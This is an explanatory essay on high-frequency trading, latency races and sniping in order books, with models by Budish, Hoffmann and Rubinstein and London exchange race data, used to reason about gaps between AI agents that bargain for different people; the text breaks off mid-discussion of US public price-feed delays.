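# What automated trading reveals about people represented by competing AI agents

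## How automated trading works and who stands behind each algorithm

In automated trading, computer programs decide when, at what price and in what quantity to buy or sell shares, futures, currencies and other assets, and send the orders to a market without a person approving each one. People on trading floors and at dealing desks still handled most financial transactions in the 1990s and early 2000s, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). Most large markets have since become almost entirely electronic.

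Each trading program acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gains or loses from the trade. The broker, algorithm or AI system that trades on the principal's behalf is the agent. Trading programs differ widely in speed and sophistication, so two decades of market data show what happens when principals with unequal agents trade with each other. Those data now interest people outside finance because AI systems have begun to bargain and buy for ordinary users.

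### An order's path through the order book

Most stock exchanges run an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Its building block is the limit order, an instruction to buy or sell a certain number of shares at a certain price or better. If a new limit order fits a standing one, the two trade at the standing order's price. If nothing fits, the new order joins the list and waits, and its owner may cancel it at any moment. Take an invented share whose book looks like this at ten in the morning:

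| Side | Price | Shares | Owner | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $50.03 | 500 | hedge fund | 9:58:10 |
| Sell | $50.02 | 300 | pension fund's broker | 9:59:04 |
| Sell | $50.02 | 200 | market maker | 9:59:01 |
| Buy | $50.00 | 200 | market maker | 9:59:01 |
| Buy | $49.99 | 600 | insurer's broker | 9:57:30 |

The spread is the gap between the best selling price and the best buying price, here two cents. The midpoint, $50.01, is a fair guess at what the share is worth. Somebody who wants 100 shares immediately pays $50.02 each, one cent above the midpoint. Traders measure such costs in basis points, or hundredths of one per cent. One cent on fifty dollars is 2 basis points, or a dollar on this purchase of about $5,000.

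Now an order arrives to buy 300 shares at up to $50.02. The exchange fills the lowest-priced sell orders first, so the hedge fund, which is asking $50.03, sells nothing. The market maker and the pension fund are both asking $50.02, so the earlier order goes first. The market maker's order came three seconds earlier, so it sells all 200 of its shares, and the pension fund sells only 100 of its 300.

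A market maker stands ready both to buy and to sell. *Orders and the order book*, a guide from the market-making firm Optiver, calls this two-way order a quote. If the market maker buys 200 shares at $50.00 and sells them at $50.02, it earns four dollars without having wanted to own the stock. The danger is adverse selection, the loss from trading with someone who knows more or reacts sooner. Suppose a buyer has good reason to think the share is worth $50.06. A market maker who sells to that buyer at $50.02 loses four cents a share, whereas a sale to an uninformed buyer earns one cent, half the two-cent spread. One informed buyer in every five therefore wipes out the profit. If there are more, the market maker has to withdraw or widen the spread, and a wider spread costs uninformed buyers money too. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) traces this account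 of the spread, as compensation for adverse selection, to a dealer model that Glosten and Milgrom published in 1985.

A trader can also suffer adverse selection when nobody has private information. With the book as it stood at ten o'clock, the price of a stock-index future jumps in Chicago, and every professional firm can work out that the share is now worth about $50.06. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer at $50.02, and a rival sends an order to buy 500 shares at that price. The exchange processes messages about any one share one at a time, in order of receipt, and Aquilina and colleagues note that it would do so even if a million arrived at the same instant. The rival's order arrives five millionths of a second before the cancellation. It takes the market maker's 200 shares, which costs the market maker eight dollars, and the market maker receives a reply that its cancellation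 came too late. The order also takes the pension fund's 300 shares, which costs the fund twelve dollars, possibly before the broker's algorithm has sent any message. Traders call this sniping. Both firms saw the same price in Chicago, and the rival profited only because its message arrived first.

### How firms buy speed

Latency is the delay between an event and the arrival of a trader's order at the market. It comes partly from distance, since no signal travels faster than light, and partly from equipment and software. Traders can reduce both parts of the delay by spending money.

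The best-documented case is the route from Chicago to New Jersey. US stock-index futures trade in the Chicago area, the stock exchanges' computers are in New Jersey, and futures prices tend to move first. Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, compared time-stamped records from both ends over 558 trading days. For every millisecond in which the futures price changed, they counted the orders that appeared in or vanished from the New Jersey books just before and after. In April 2010, the fastest fibre-optic lines allowed a response after 7.25 to 7.95 milliseconds. Later that year, a shorter cable, which press reports priced at about $300 million, cut the delay to roughly 6.65 milliseconds. Firms then built chains of microwave towers, because a signal travels faster through air than through glass, and the best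 links cut the delay to between 4.2 and 5.2 milliseconds, compared with 3.93 milliseconds for light itself. Laughlin and colleagues estimated that these improvements, which saved about three milliseconds, cost more than $500 million, including five years of running costs.

Firms also pay to shorten the last few metres. Exchanges rent out space for traders' computers inside their own data centres, a service that the industry calls co-location. The price list of the New York Stock Exchange, in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2025), sets the dearest connection in its New Jersey data centre at $24,000 a month from January 2026, on top of an initial $15,000. (The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator.)

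Traders pay separately for data. US exchanges jointly supply a public feed of prices and trades, and they also sell direct feeds that arrive sooner and carry more detail. In the speech *The Nexus of Equity Market Structure and Investor Relations*, Redfearn (2019), then the SEC's head of trading and markets, called this a two-tiered system and reported complaints from brokers and institutional investors that they could no longer compete using the public feed. Redfearn cited an industry group's calculation that the fastest data and connections to the major exchanges cost $194,000 a month in 2017, up from $72,000 five years before. Some firms have also built their algorithms into hardware, which is faster than running them as software. According to Aquilina and colleagues, traders measured the race for speed in milliseconds around 2011 and in microseconds or even nanoseconds (billionths of a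 second) by 2021.

Most of these costs are fixed, so a firm that trades all day in thousands of shares can spread them over many transactions. Somebody who buys a hundred shares a month can't do this and has no reason to.

### Three kinds of principal

The firms that buy the most speed mainly trade their own money. High-frequency trading is automated trading, usually with the firm's own money, whose profit depends on very low latency. Laughlin and colleagues collected estimates that fewer than 2 per cent of registered trading firms accounted for between 50 and 80 per cent of the volume on US stock exchanges around 2010. A firm trading its own money is a principal that builds its own agent, sees the result of every trade and keeps whatever a faster algorithm earns. Many of these firms are market makers, and the same firm may cancel its own stale quote at one moment and snipe another firm's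 at the next. Their presence also has some benefit for other investors, since early research that Aldridge reviews found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads.

A pension fund is much further from the order book. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes the steps in between. A portfolio manager decides to buy, and the fund's trading desk picks a broker and one of the broker's algorithms. The desk may also limit the price or the algorithm's share of market volume. The algorithm then splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders and spreads them over time and across trading venues. The paper draws on records of 2.3 million parent orders that 961 institutions gave to one large broker between 2012 and 2016. The average parent order was for $287,000 of stock, traded over 84 minutes. Together the parent orders produced more than 300 million child orders,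 or about 130 per parent order.

The slicing is meant to hide the fund's intentions, but it only partly succeeds. Prices moved against the fund by an average of 0.84 basis points within ten seconds of the algorithm posting a patient child order, one that waits in the book and may never trade. The average was 2.03 basis points for child orders priced to trade immediately. Unlike a high-frequency trader, this kind of algorithm must complete a large purchase that someone else has already decided on, while other traders watch the book for signs of it.

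A broker's speed may not help its customers. Sagade, Scharnowski and Westheide (2026), in *Broker colocation and the execution costs of customer and proprietary orders*, studied 11,724 large orders in European shares from May 2013. They measured each order's cost as the difference between its average price and the midpoint of the spread just before its first trade. Among brokers that traded both for customers and for themselves, customers' orders cost about 9 basis points more than comparable orders of the broker's own, or around €510 on an average order of about €570,000. Co-location lowered the cost of brokers' own orders by about 6 basis points but had no measurable effect on the cost of customers' orders. The data are old, and because the comparison is observational, customers' orders may have been harder to execute in ways the records don't capture. Still, Sagade and colleagues found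 that neither exchange fees nor execution risk explained the difference. Their evidence suggests less active monitoring of customers' orders, either because brokers have less incentive to take care over them or because customers choose poor algorithms and settings.

When an individual taps "buy" in a retail broker's app, the broker usually passes the order to a wholesaler, a trading firm such as Citadel Securities or Virtu that fills such orders itself, away from the exchanges. In 2022 Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said in remarks carried by Markets Media that more than 90 per cent of individuals' orders for immediate execution went to a small group of wholesalers that pay brokers for them. MEMX, one of the exchanges, reports in *Retail Trading Insights* that by June 2025 wholesalers accounted for 34 per cent of US share volume and exchanges for 48 per cent.

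In a disclosure for the second quarter of 2026, the broker Ally states that Citadel Securities pays it up to $0.0022 a share, or 22 cents on a hundred shares, for orders that can trade at once. In return, Ally must regularly attest that substantially all the orders come from natural persons and not from trading algorithms. The likely reason is that wholesalers want to avoid adverse selection. A saver trading on a phone has almost certainly not just reacted to a price jump in Chicago, so a wholesaler will pay for the chance to take the other side of the trade. The individual deals directly with one of the fastest firms in the market, through a broker whom that firm pays. Competition and regulation both help keep the price fair, but the regulation may change. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the rule that stops a venue from filling an order at a worse price than a protected quote displayed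 elsewhere, as Finance Magnates reported in *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*.

The fastest algorithms mostly serve the firms that own them, while slower investors reach the market through intermediaries with interests of their own. There are many such investors. Redfearn put the share of US households with money in the capital markets, directly or through funds, at 52 per cent or more, and few of those households could name the algorithm that trades for them.

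### AI agents that deal with each other for people

Trading algorithms exchange little more than prices and quantities. Software agents built on large language models can also search, ask questions, haggle and pay. Aldridge describes their arrival as a third wave of market automation, after electronic order books and high-frequency trading. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example in which two people want the same holiday lodging on the same date. One cares most about the beach and the other about public transport, and each has an AI assistant that has learned its user's tastes. The assistants bid for the lodging through a third agent that handles the booking. One assistant may withdraw if the other compensates it, and it can spend that compensation on its user's next errand.

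One assistant may be better than the other. It might infer from a few messages that the other user would settle for somewhere inland, and offer very little in return for that concession. Or it might complete the booking while the other assistant is still comparing prices. This is an agent gap, a difference in speed, skill, information or computing power between the agents of two principals who deal with each other. The five millionths of a second between the rival's order and the market maker's cancellation were also an agent gap. The term doesn't cover differences between the principals themselves. A rich traveller can have a weak assistant, and a traveller who is desperate for a particular week will pay more whichever assistant does the bargaining.

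Tomašev and colleagues expect assistants to bargain at ever higher frequency. They call the result "high-frequency negotiation" and suggest that it could become as important to future societies as high-frequency trading is today. They also warn that people with the most capable agents may gain substantially more from it than others.

The comparison rests on the inference that losses among unequal trading algorithms predict losses among people represented by unequal AI agents. This inference could be wrong if clients of weaker trading algorithms lose very little, or lose for reasons unrelated to the gap between algorithms, such as a broker's indifference. It could also be wrong if the gap causes losses only under rules specific to an order book, where a message that arrives a few microseconds sooner takes everything on offer. Researchers can test these possibilities with exchange records,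 crash investigations and changes in market rules. Experiments with AI agents are needed to test whether bargaining over a seaside holiday is similar enough to trading in an order book for the evidence to apply.

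## Models of what an advantage is worth and who pays for it

A market maker who expects to lose eight dollars to a faster rival now and then will charge for it in advance by widening the spread. Investors who took no part in the race therefore pay part of the cost of a speed gap between two trading firms. In one influential model they pay for the whole race, but in others some of them gain from having fast firms in the market. When two parties bargain alone, by contrast, the one with the weaker agent bears the loss.

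### The price of being sniped

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, traced the speed race to the design of the continuous order book. In their model, nobody has private information and holding shares costs nothing, which removes the usual reasons for a spread. The share's value equals a public signal, such as a futures price, that jumps at random moments and is seen by everyone at the same instant. Investors arrive at random, and each wants to buy or sell one share immediately. N equally fast trading firms are always present, and any of them may post quotes or snipe.

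Sniping keeps the spread above zero, although Budish (2023) points out in the lecture *Viewpoint* that one would expect competition to push it to zero under these conditions. When the signal jumps, the quoting firm tries to cancel its quote and the other N − 1 firms try to snipe it. All of them are equally fast, so chance decides whose message arrives first. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) gives the quoting firm's probability of losing to one of its N − 1 opponents as (N − 1)/N. That is 50 per cent with two firms, 80 per cent with five and 95 per cent with twenty. Faster equipment doesn't improve these odds if every firm buys it.

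To find the spread, call half of it h. The quoting firm earns h from each investor. If the value jumps by an amount J that is larger than h, the winning sniper gains J − h and the quoting firm loses the same amount. (If J is smaller than h, sniping doesn't pay.) Let L be the sniping prize per minute, which is the number of jumps a minute times the average of J − h, counting small jumps as zero. Then the two roles earn, per minute:

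- quoting: investors × h − L × (N − 1)/N
- sniping: L/N for each sniper

A firm can switch roles whenever it likes, so in equilibrium both must pay equally well. If quoting paid better, snipers would start to quote and undercut the spread. If it paid worse, the quoting firm would withdraw and snipe. Setting the two lines equal and moving the sniping terms to one side gives the equilibrium condition:

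investors per minute × h = L

Suppose ten investors arrive every minute, each paying h cents, and the value jumps by six cents once a minute. Then 10h = 6 − h, so h is 6/11, or about 0.55 cents. The investors together pay 5.45 cents a minute, which equals the sniping prize. With five firms, the quoting firm collects 5.45 cents a minute, loses an average of 4.36 cents in races and keeps 1.09 cents. Each of the four snipers wins one race in five and also makes an average of 1.09 cents a minute.

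The spread depends heavily on how many investors share the cost. If only one investor arrives each minute, h = 6 − h and the half-spread is three cents. Large orders also cost more per share. Suppose only two of the ten investors want a second share. A market maker who offers one earns the half-spread on it from two investors a minute, but a sniper takes it after every jump, so 2h = 6 − h and the half-spread on that share is two cents. In an earlier version of the paper, Budish and colleagues (2013) explain that order books are thinner than they need to be because sniping losses grow in proportion to the quantity on offer, while revenue from investors doesn't. A pension fund that trades in bulk would be affected more than somebody buying a hundred shares. Budish and colleagues claim only that spreads are wider than they would be without sniping, not that they are wider than before electronic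 trading.

All the firms so far have been equally fast, but Aquilina and colleagues show that the model also has an equilibrium in which slower firms post quotes. In the example, a slow firm collects 5.45 cents a minute from investors and loses the same amount to snipers, because it loses every race. It therefore breaks even at the same spread that makes fast firms indifferent between quoting and sniping. Being slow costs it the 1.09 cents a minute that a fast firm would earn. These figures are averages over many trades, so a fund with a single order in the book when the price jumps can still lose money.

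### Where the money goes

Firms keep joining the race for speed until the profit no longer covers the cost. In the example, five firms can compete if the necessary equipment costs 1.09 cents a minute, and ten can if it costs half as much. Investors pay 5.45 cents a minute in both cases, because neither the number of firms nor the price of equipment appears in the equilibrium condition. Budish concludes that investors ultimately bear everything that trading firms spend on speed. On this account, investors paid for the cables and microwave towers between Chicago and New Jersey through spreads a fraction of a cent wider than they might otherwise have been.

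The firms themselves would prefer not to race. Budish and colleagues describe their position as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by choosing the selfish option whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither chose it. Put two firms into the example, with a half-spread of 0.55 cents, and let speed cost two cents a minute. If they are equally fast they split the 5.45 cents evenly. If only one is fast, it takes everything. Their profits in cents a minute are then:

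| | Firm B stays slow | Firm B buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A stays slow** | A 2.73, B 2.73 | A 0, B 3.45 |
| **Firm A buys speed** | A 3.45, B 0 | A 0.73, B 0.73 |

Each firm gains by buying speed whether or not the other does, so both buy it and each ends up with 0.73 cents instead of the 2.73 it would have had if neither did. Investors pay 5.45 cents in all four cases, so an agreement between the firms not to buy speed would raise their profits without helping investors. Investors gain only if the market's rules make sniping harder, which is why Budish and colleagues propose batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders over a short interval and clears them together at one price.

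Here a faster firm changes who wins the prize but not its size, which depends on how far the price jumps, whereas in most industries competition shrinks an easy profit. Budish and colleagues checked this with the S&P 500 future in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. In 2011, the two prices moved almost together when measured over a minute, with a correlation of 0.98. Over ten milliseconds the correlation was only 0.09, so for a moment after one price jumped, a fast trader could predict the other. The median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit per unit traded stayed at about 0.08 index points throughout, and the number of opportunities rose and fell with volatility. This evidence is old and covers only one pair of securities, but it is what we would expect if competing on speed doesn't use up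 the prize.

### When fast traders help slow ones

In the sniping model, any firm fast enough to cancel its own stale quotes is also fast enough to snipe other firms' quotes, so the protection a firm gains from speed is offset by its rivals' speed. In other economists' models, speed mainly protects the trader who posts an offer. That trader can then afford to offer a better price, which may benefit slower traders.

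*A dynamic limit order market with fast and slow traders* (Hoffmann, 2011) starts from a market where traders arrive one after another. Each either accepts a standing offer or posts a new one, which lasts until the next trader arrives. A simplified example shows why speed matters. A share has a market value of $50.00. A buyer values it at three cents above the market value and a seller at three cents below, so a trade between them creates six cents of benefit. The buyer posts a bid, and before the seller arrives, news moves the market value up or down by five cents.

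A slow buyer can't revise the bid after the news arrives. The seller would accept $50.02 whether the news is good or bad, but the buyer would gain six cents after good news and lose four after bad news, an average gain of one cent. The seller would accept $49.92 only after bad news, so the buyer would gain six cents half of the time, an average of three. The buyer therefore bids $49.92, and after good news a trade that would have benefited both doesn't happen. A fast buyer waits for the news, bids $50.02 if it is good and $49.92 if it is bad, and so trades every time and gains six cents.

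Speed has doubled the number of trades in this example and given the buyer all of the extra benefit, since the seller receives the lowest price he or she would accept. In Hoffmann's full model, that lowest price depends on what the seller could earn by refusing and posting an offer instead. A slow trader's offers can go stale, so refusing is worth less to slow traders than to fast ones, and fast traders can make them accept worse prices. Slow traders also respond by posting offers that are less likely to trade. Total trading rises when prices are volatile, because protection from stale offers matters more then, and falls when prices are calm. Slow traders as a group lose from the presence of fast ones unless it moves the market from an equilibrium with little trade to one with much more.

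Hoffmann's model therefore supports fast trading less than its mechanism suggests. In a later version of the paper, Hoffmann (2012) calls speed a source of market power that lets fast traders extract profits from others and sets off a costly arms race. Speed is also valuable only while other traders are slow. In the 2011 draft, a market of only fast traders works exactly like a market of only slow ones.

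*Need for Speed?* (Menkveld and Zoican, 2017) studies the speed of the exchange itself. On a faster exchange, a market maker can update quotes sooner after news, which reduces the risk of a loss and narrows the spread. But the quotes also become more likely to meet fast speculators, whom Menkveld and Zoican call bandits, and less likely to meet ordinary investors, which widens the spread. Which effect is larger depends on how often news arrives compared with how often ordinary investors do. The half-spread in the sniping example depends on the same ratio, and cutting the number of investors from ten a minute to one raised it from 0.55 cents to three. An earlier version of the paper reports that a speed upgrade at the exchange operator Nasdaq OMX widened the spread.

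The losers are different when some traders have private information, as in *High Frequency Trading Strategic Competition between Slow and Fast Traders* (2019), where the fast informed traders can act on it more often than the slow ones. By the time the slow ones act, prices already reflect most of what they know, so they earn less than they would in a market without fast traders. They might be funds that paid for research. Savers and others who trade without private information, for example because they need cash, benefit from fast trading, but only if there are at least two fast traders.

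Three assumptions account for most of the disagreement. The first is whether speed helps more with cancelling than with sniping. If several market makers could always cancel in time, the sniping prize in the example would vanish, and competition between them would push the spread towards zero. If only one could, it would just have to undercut its slow rivals, who need 0.55 cents to break even, and it would keep nearly all the benefit. The second is whether investors trade at any price. In the sniping model they do, so speed can't create new trades to offset its cost, whereas Hoffmann's traders turn down bad prices. The third is whether the valuable information is public or private.

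The sniping model's assumption about speed seems more realistic for today's largest share markets, because several firms in them are about equally fast and the same firm both quotes and snipes. Hoffmann set out to model the difference between high-frequency firms and human traders, which fits a market where few participants have fast machines. The evidence that spreads narrowed as algorithms replaced people is compatible with both models, because algorithms may have made trading much cheaper although sniping keeps it more expensive than it could be.

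### Two parties bargaining alone

An order book brings many buyers and sellers together, but two assistants haggling over a price may have nobody else to trade with. The standard theory for that case is a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two parties, A and B, have $100 to divide. A proposes a split, and B either accepts it or makes a counterproposal. They keep alternating until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each party values money less the later it is agreed. If A's discount factor, d1, is 0.99, then a dollar agreed one round later is worth 99 cents to A now. B's discount factor is d2.

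The solution follows from what each side could get by refusing. Let x be the fraction that A receives when A makes the offer, and y the fraction that B receives when B makes it. If B refuses, B gets y one round later, which is worth d2 × y now. A therefore offers exactly that much and no more, so 1 − x = d2 × y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = d1 × x. Combining the two equations gives:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

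If both discount factors are 0.95, A gets $51 and B gets $49. A's small lead comes from making the opening offer. If A's factor rises to 0.99 while B's stays at 0.95, A gets $84 and B gets $16. If B made the opening offer instead, A would still get $83.

A difference in speed between two agents has the same effect as a difference in patience between their principals, though only the difference in speed is an agent gap. Suppose a deal loses 1 per cent of its value every minute for both principals, and A's agent needs one minute to prepare a counteroffer while B's needs five. Whoever refuses an offer has to wait for their own agent's next one, so A's factor is 0.99 and B's is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 0.95. A's principal gets about $84 again. If both agents become a hundred times faster, A's principal still gets $83, because the split depends on the ratio between the two delays. In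 an order book, by contrast, a lead of a few microseconds wins everything on offer, however small that lead is in proportion to the delays.

Real bargaining probably doesn't follow this logic down to tiny delays. If a day's delay costs 1 per cent of a $300 booking, one second costs far less than a cent, and hardly anyone would give up five-sixths of the gains to avoid it. Rubinstein also assumed that each side knows the other's discount factor and reasons perfectly, which is why the parties in his model settle at the first offer. The formula is more useful for predicting who loses than for predicting how much they lose.

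Bargainers can also get into an arms race. Suppose an upgrade from 0.95 to 0.99 costs $10. If only A buys it, A ends up with $74 after paying for it, and B gets $16. B then has good reason to buy it too, which leaves each with about $40, compared with about $50 if neither had upgraded. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, but here the two parties pay for the upgrades themselves because there are no outside investors to charge.

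Having another possible partner limits how much B can lose. If B can get $30 from another deal, A has to leave B at least $30 and can take no more than $70, however slow B's agent is. Markets with many traders constantly offer such alternatives. Aldridge cites a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which programs bid in an auction with several buyers and sellers. The programs bid at random, except that they could not make loss-making trades, and captured nearly as much of the possible gains from trade as people did. That result concerns only the total, however, and a market can realise almost all the possible gains while the better agents take most of them.

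Some deals fail because neither side knows what the other would accept. Aldridge cites a theorem that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation, where either might value the item more. No procedure can ensure that they make every worthwhile deal if both are free to walk away, honesty must be in each one's interest, and nobody subsidises them. An agent that can work out the other side's limit, like the holiday assistant that guesses its rival would settle for somewhere inland, avoids some of these failures. It can also push the price almost to that limit, at the other principal's expense.

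### Different predictions about who pays

If an investor in the sniping example replaces a poor algorithm with a better one that is still too slow to win races, she continues to pay 0.55 cents a share when she trades immediately, as does everyone else who trades that way. In Rubinstein's model, raising B's discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 when the opponent's is already 0.99 increases B's share from $16 to about $50. The charge in the sniping model is thus small and spread over all investors, and an individual can do little about it, whereas the loss in the bargaining model is large and falls on one principal, who could recover most of it with a better agent.

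The two cases also differ in who receives the money. In the sniping model, once enough firms have joined the race, investors' payments go largely to the makers of cables, towers and chips. In bargaining, what B loses goes to A, so A has a strong incentive to keep a better agent than B's.

Clients would also have different chances of noticing the two kinds of loss. In the sniping model, all investors pay the same spread, so a client who compared her trading costs with theirs would find nothing wrong. To detect the loss, she would have to compare a market with more sniping to one with less. A bargaining loss would show up in a comparison between clients who want similar things but have different agents, if anyone collected the data.

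These differences don't exactly match the difference between order books and private haggling. In the European Central Bank's version of the paper, Hoffmann describes slow traders in an order book as losing bargaining power relative to fast ones, and they pay more for the same share. If exchange records show that all investors' costs rise together when racing intensifies, the sniping model is the better guide to who pays. If only slow investors' costs rise, even an order book can penalise people for having the weaker agent.

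## Measurements of speed races in exchange records

If the sniping model is right, investors pay for speed races through the spread, where they can't see the cost. Budish and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this cost using the prices of the S&P 500 future and the New York fund that tracks the same index. A trader who bought the cheaper one and sold the more expensive one at every opportunity would have earned about $75 million a year.

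That figure is for a perfectly fast trader in one pair of securities. Researchers can't use it to work out what real firms earned or whose quotes they sniped, and there is no obvious way to scale it up to thousands of other related prices. To do these things, they need to observe the races.

### How failed messages reveal a race

The usual record of an order book lists every new order, cancellation and trade, but leaves out messages that fail. Suppose a market maker's offer has gone stale and a rival buys it. Seven millionths of a second later, another firm's order arrives and expires because nothing is left to buy. The market maker's cancellation then arrives too late. The order-book record contains only the purchase, so the two failed attempts can be found only in the exchange's message log.

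Aquilina and colleagues analysed these logs from the London Stock Exchange, which the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, had obtained using its legal powers. The logs contain about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015, and cover the shares of the 350 largest listed UK companies (the FTSE 350). A single clock stamped each message as it reached the outer edge of the exchange's network, so the order of arrival is accurate to about a microsecond (a millionth of a second).

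A race requires at least two participants to act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book. At least one must try to trade against a standing order, while the others either try the same or try to cancel, and at least one participant must succeed and another fail. The messages must also arrive so close together that the second sender can't have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed at least 29 more to respond. Two messages separated by less than the sum of those times are probably separate reactions to the same news, such as a price change in Chicago. Aquilina and colleagues never allowed a gap of more than 500 microseconds, because over longer periods the second firm might have seen newer information.

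Aquilina and colleagues found 537 races a day in an average FTSE 100 share (one of the hundred largest). If messages arrived at random, two that could form a race would arrive within 500 microseconds of each other about four times a day.

### Who wins and whose quotes they take

The average FTSE 100 share had about one race a minute. Shares in the next 250 companies had an average of 70 a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the message that arrived later won because of small random delays inside the exchange's systems. Races in the average FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day, but about 22 per cent of FTSE 100 trading happened during races.

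Six firms won 82 per cent of races and lost 87 per cent of them, since they were mostly racing each other. The owner of a sniped quote loses money, while a firm that fails to snipe it only misses a profit. Firms outside the top six owned 58 per cent of the quotes that traded in races but took only about 20 per cent. Four of the top six took five times as much as they provided. Trades in which one of these four took a quote from a firm outside the top six made up about a third of race volume, more than any other combination.

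The slower firms tried to cancel in about 8 per cent of the races that involved their quotes, compared with 35 per cent for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues guess that by the time a slow firm realises its quote is stale, the exchange has already told it about the trade. On quotes that traded in races, the slower firms lost 1.9 basis points and the top six lost 1.7, measured against the midpoint ten seconds later. Across all their quotes, including those that traded outside races, the slower firms lost an average of 0.30 basis points and the top six lost 0.09.

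The difference of about 0.2 basis points is the nearest thing in these records to a measure of what a slower agent costs someone who posts quotes, though it may partly reflect differences in the orders themselves. A pension fund that posts an order and waits because it wants the shares might also accept a loss of 0.30 basis points, since buying immediately would have cost it a half-spread of about 3 basis points.

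A client's own algorithm may also start a race. About 12 per cent of races came less than 100 microseconds after a change in the best price that fits a model in which a broker's algorithm posts an unusually generous quote and fast firms rush to take it. Firms outside the top six provided a larger share of the quotes in these races, 71 per cent. The logs record the firms that sent the messages but not their clients, so we can't tell how many of these orders belonged to pension funds.

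Evidence from Sweden suggests that a firm's earnings depend on its speed relative to its rivals. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2019) found that differences in relative latency accounted for large differences in high-frequency firms' trading performance. Firms that rose in the speed ranking after upgrading their co-location also began to perform better. An earlier version of the paper found that the industry's revenues did not become less concentrated over five years, and that new entrants were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave.

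The evidence from upgrades is stronger than a simple correlation, although a firm that buys faster equipment may also be improving its trading in other ways. Speed helped firms with market making and risk management as well as with trading on short-lived information, and the study doesn't measure profits from sniping separately. It also doesn't measure what a pension fund loses, because it compares high-frequency firms only with one another.

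### What half a basis point costs

The average race in London was worth about £2, or half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move). About a fifth of races were unprofitable one second later, presumably because the news that triggered them was an unreliable guide to the share's value. Race profits across the FTSE 350 totalled about £132,000 a day.

Dividing the profits from races by the value of all trading outside races gives 0.53 basis points, which Aquilina and colleagues describe as a tax on trading. The half-spread averaged just over 3 basis points, so they conclude that eliminating such races would reduce the cost of immediate trades by about 17 per cent. This reduction is predicted from the measured profits using the sniping model, in which competition between market makers passes the whole saving on to investors.

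At 0.5 basis points, a saver who buys $5,000 of shares pays an extra 25 cents. Suppose another saver has $100,000 in a pension fund that replaces half its shares every year. The fund sells $50,000 of shares on her behalf and buys another $50,000, which costs her $5 a year. If the fund has a million members like her, it manages $100 billion and loses $5 million a year.

Aquilina and colleagues say that ordinary households need not worry about this cost when deciding how to save, but that it matters to large investors. The arithmetic supports both points, although the fund's $5 million loss is the sum of $5 losses by a million members, each of whom loses too little to justify doing anything about it.

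Other weaknesses in an agent can cost far more than slowness. Half a basis point on the average order in Sagade and colleagues' study is less than €30, compared with the extra €510 or so that brokers' customers paid. The two figures come from different markets and years, but they suggest that a fund should worry more about whether its broker is attentive than whether it is fast.

### From London in 2015 to the rest of the world

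The results depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. Aquilina and colleagues repeated the analysis with fixed windows, from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds:

| Longest gap allowed | Share of trading in races | Cost to other trading (basis points) | Predicted saving without races | Worldwide profits, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.22 | 7% | $2.3 billion |
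| Main method (about 200 on average) | 21% | 0.53 | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 1.31 | 42% | $8.4 billion |

The longest window captures races between firms with very different technology, which makes it relevant to gaps between AI agents. It probably also includes some firms reacting to the first trade rather than to the original news.

Even the longest window misses some sniping. If one firm is so far ahead that its rivals can see they have lost, they don't send a message, and without a failed message the method doesn't count a race. The same happens when a single fast firm takes a slow investor's stale order and nobody else tries. The method therefore detects races between closely matched firms but often misses trades where one firm is far ahead. Some of the missed trades may be better described as trading on private information, because the winner understood the news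 well before anyone else did.

Aquilina and colleagues estimated the worldwide figure by multiplying the London rate, 0.42 basis points of all trading, by the value of share trading reported by exchanges around the world in 2018. On the 43 days in London, race profits were almost proportional to the value of shares traded, which explained 81 per cent of the daily variation. Adjusting for differences in volatility as well changed the worldwide total only slightly, to $4.7 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy and volatile, the estimate was between $6.5 billion and $7 billion.

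The relationship is strong within one exchange over nine weeks, but other exchanges may have a different rate. Three US exchange groups account for about $2.8 billion of the $4.8 billion, although none of the data came from the United States. The same US share trades on more than a dozen exchanges, and each price change on one of them can start a race on the others, so the rate there could well be higher. The total leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and private trading venues, but includes some opening and closing auctions where this kind of race doesn't occur. I would take "$5 billion" to mean billions, rather than millions or hundreds of billions.

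### The cost of slow public prices

*How rigged are stock markets?* (Bartlett and McCrary, 2019) provides the best American evidence, which seems at first to contradict these results. It used trading records for the 30 shares of the Dow Jones index between August 2015 and June 2016 to test two suspicions raised by the delay in the US public price feed. The first is that a wholesaler might notice that a share has become cheaper and still sell it to a customer at the old price. The second is that a fast firm might snipe orders whose prices automatically follow the public feed.

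New rules had required exchanges to report the microsecond at which each quote changed. On average, the change reached the public feed 1,128 microseconds later. For every trade, Bartlett and McCrary could therefore compare the best price on the public feed with the best price someone with no delay would have seen. They focused on trades at the public price, which totaled $3.7 trillion.

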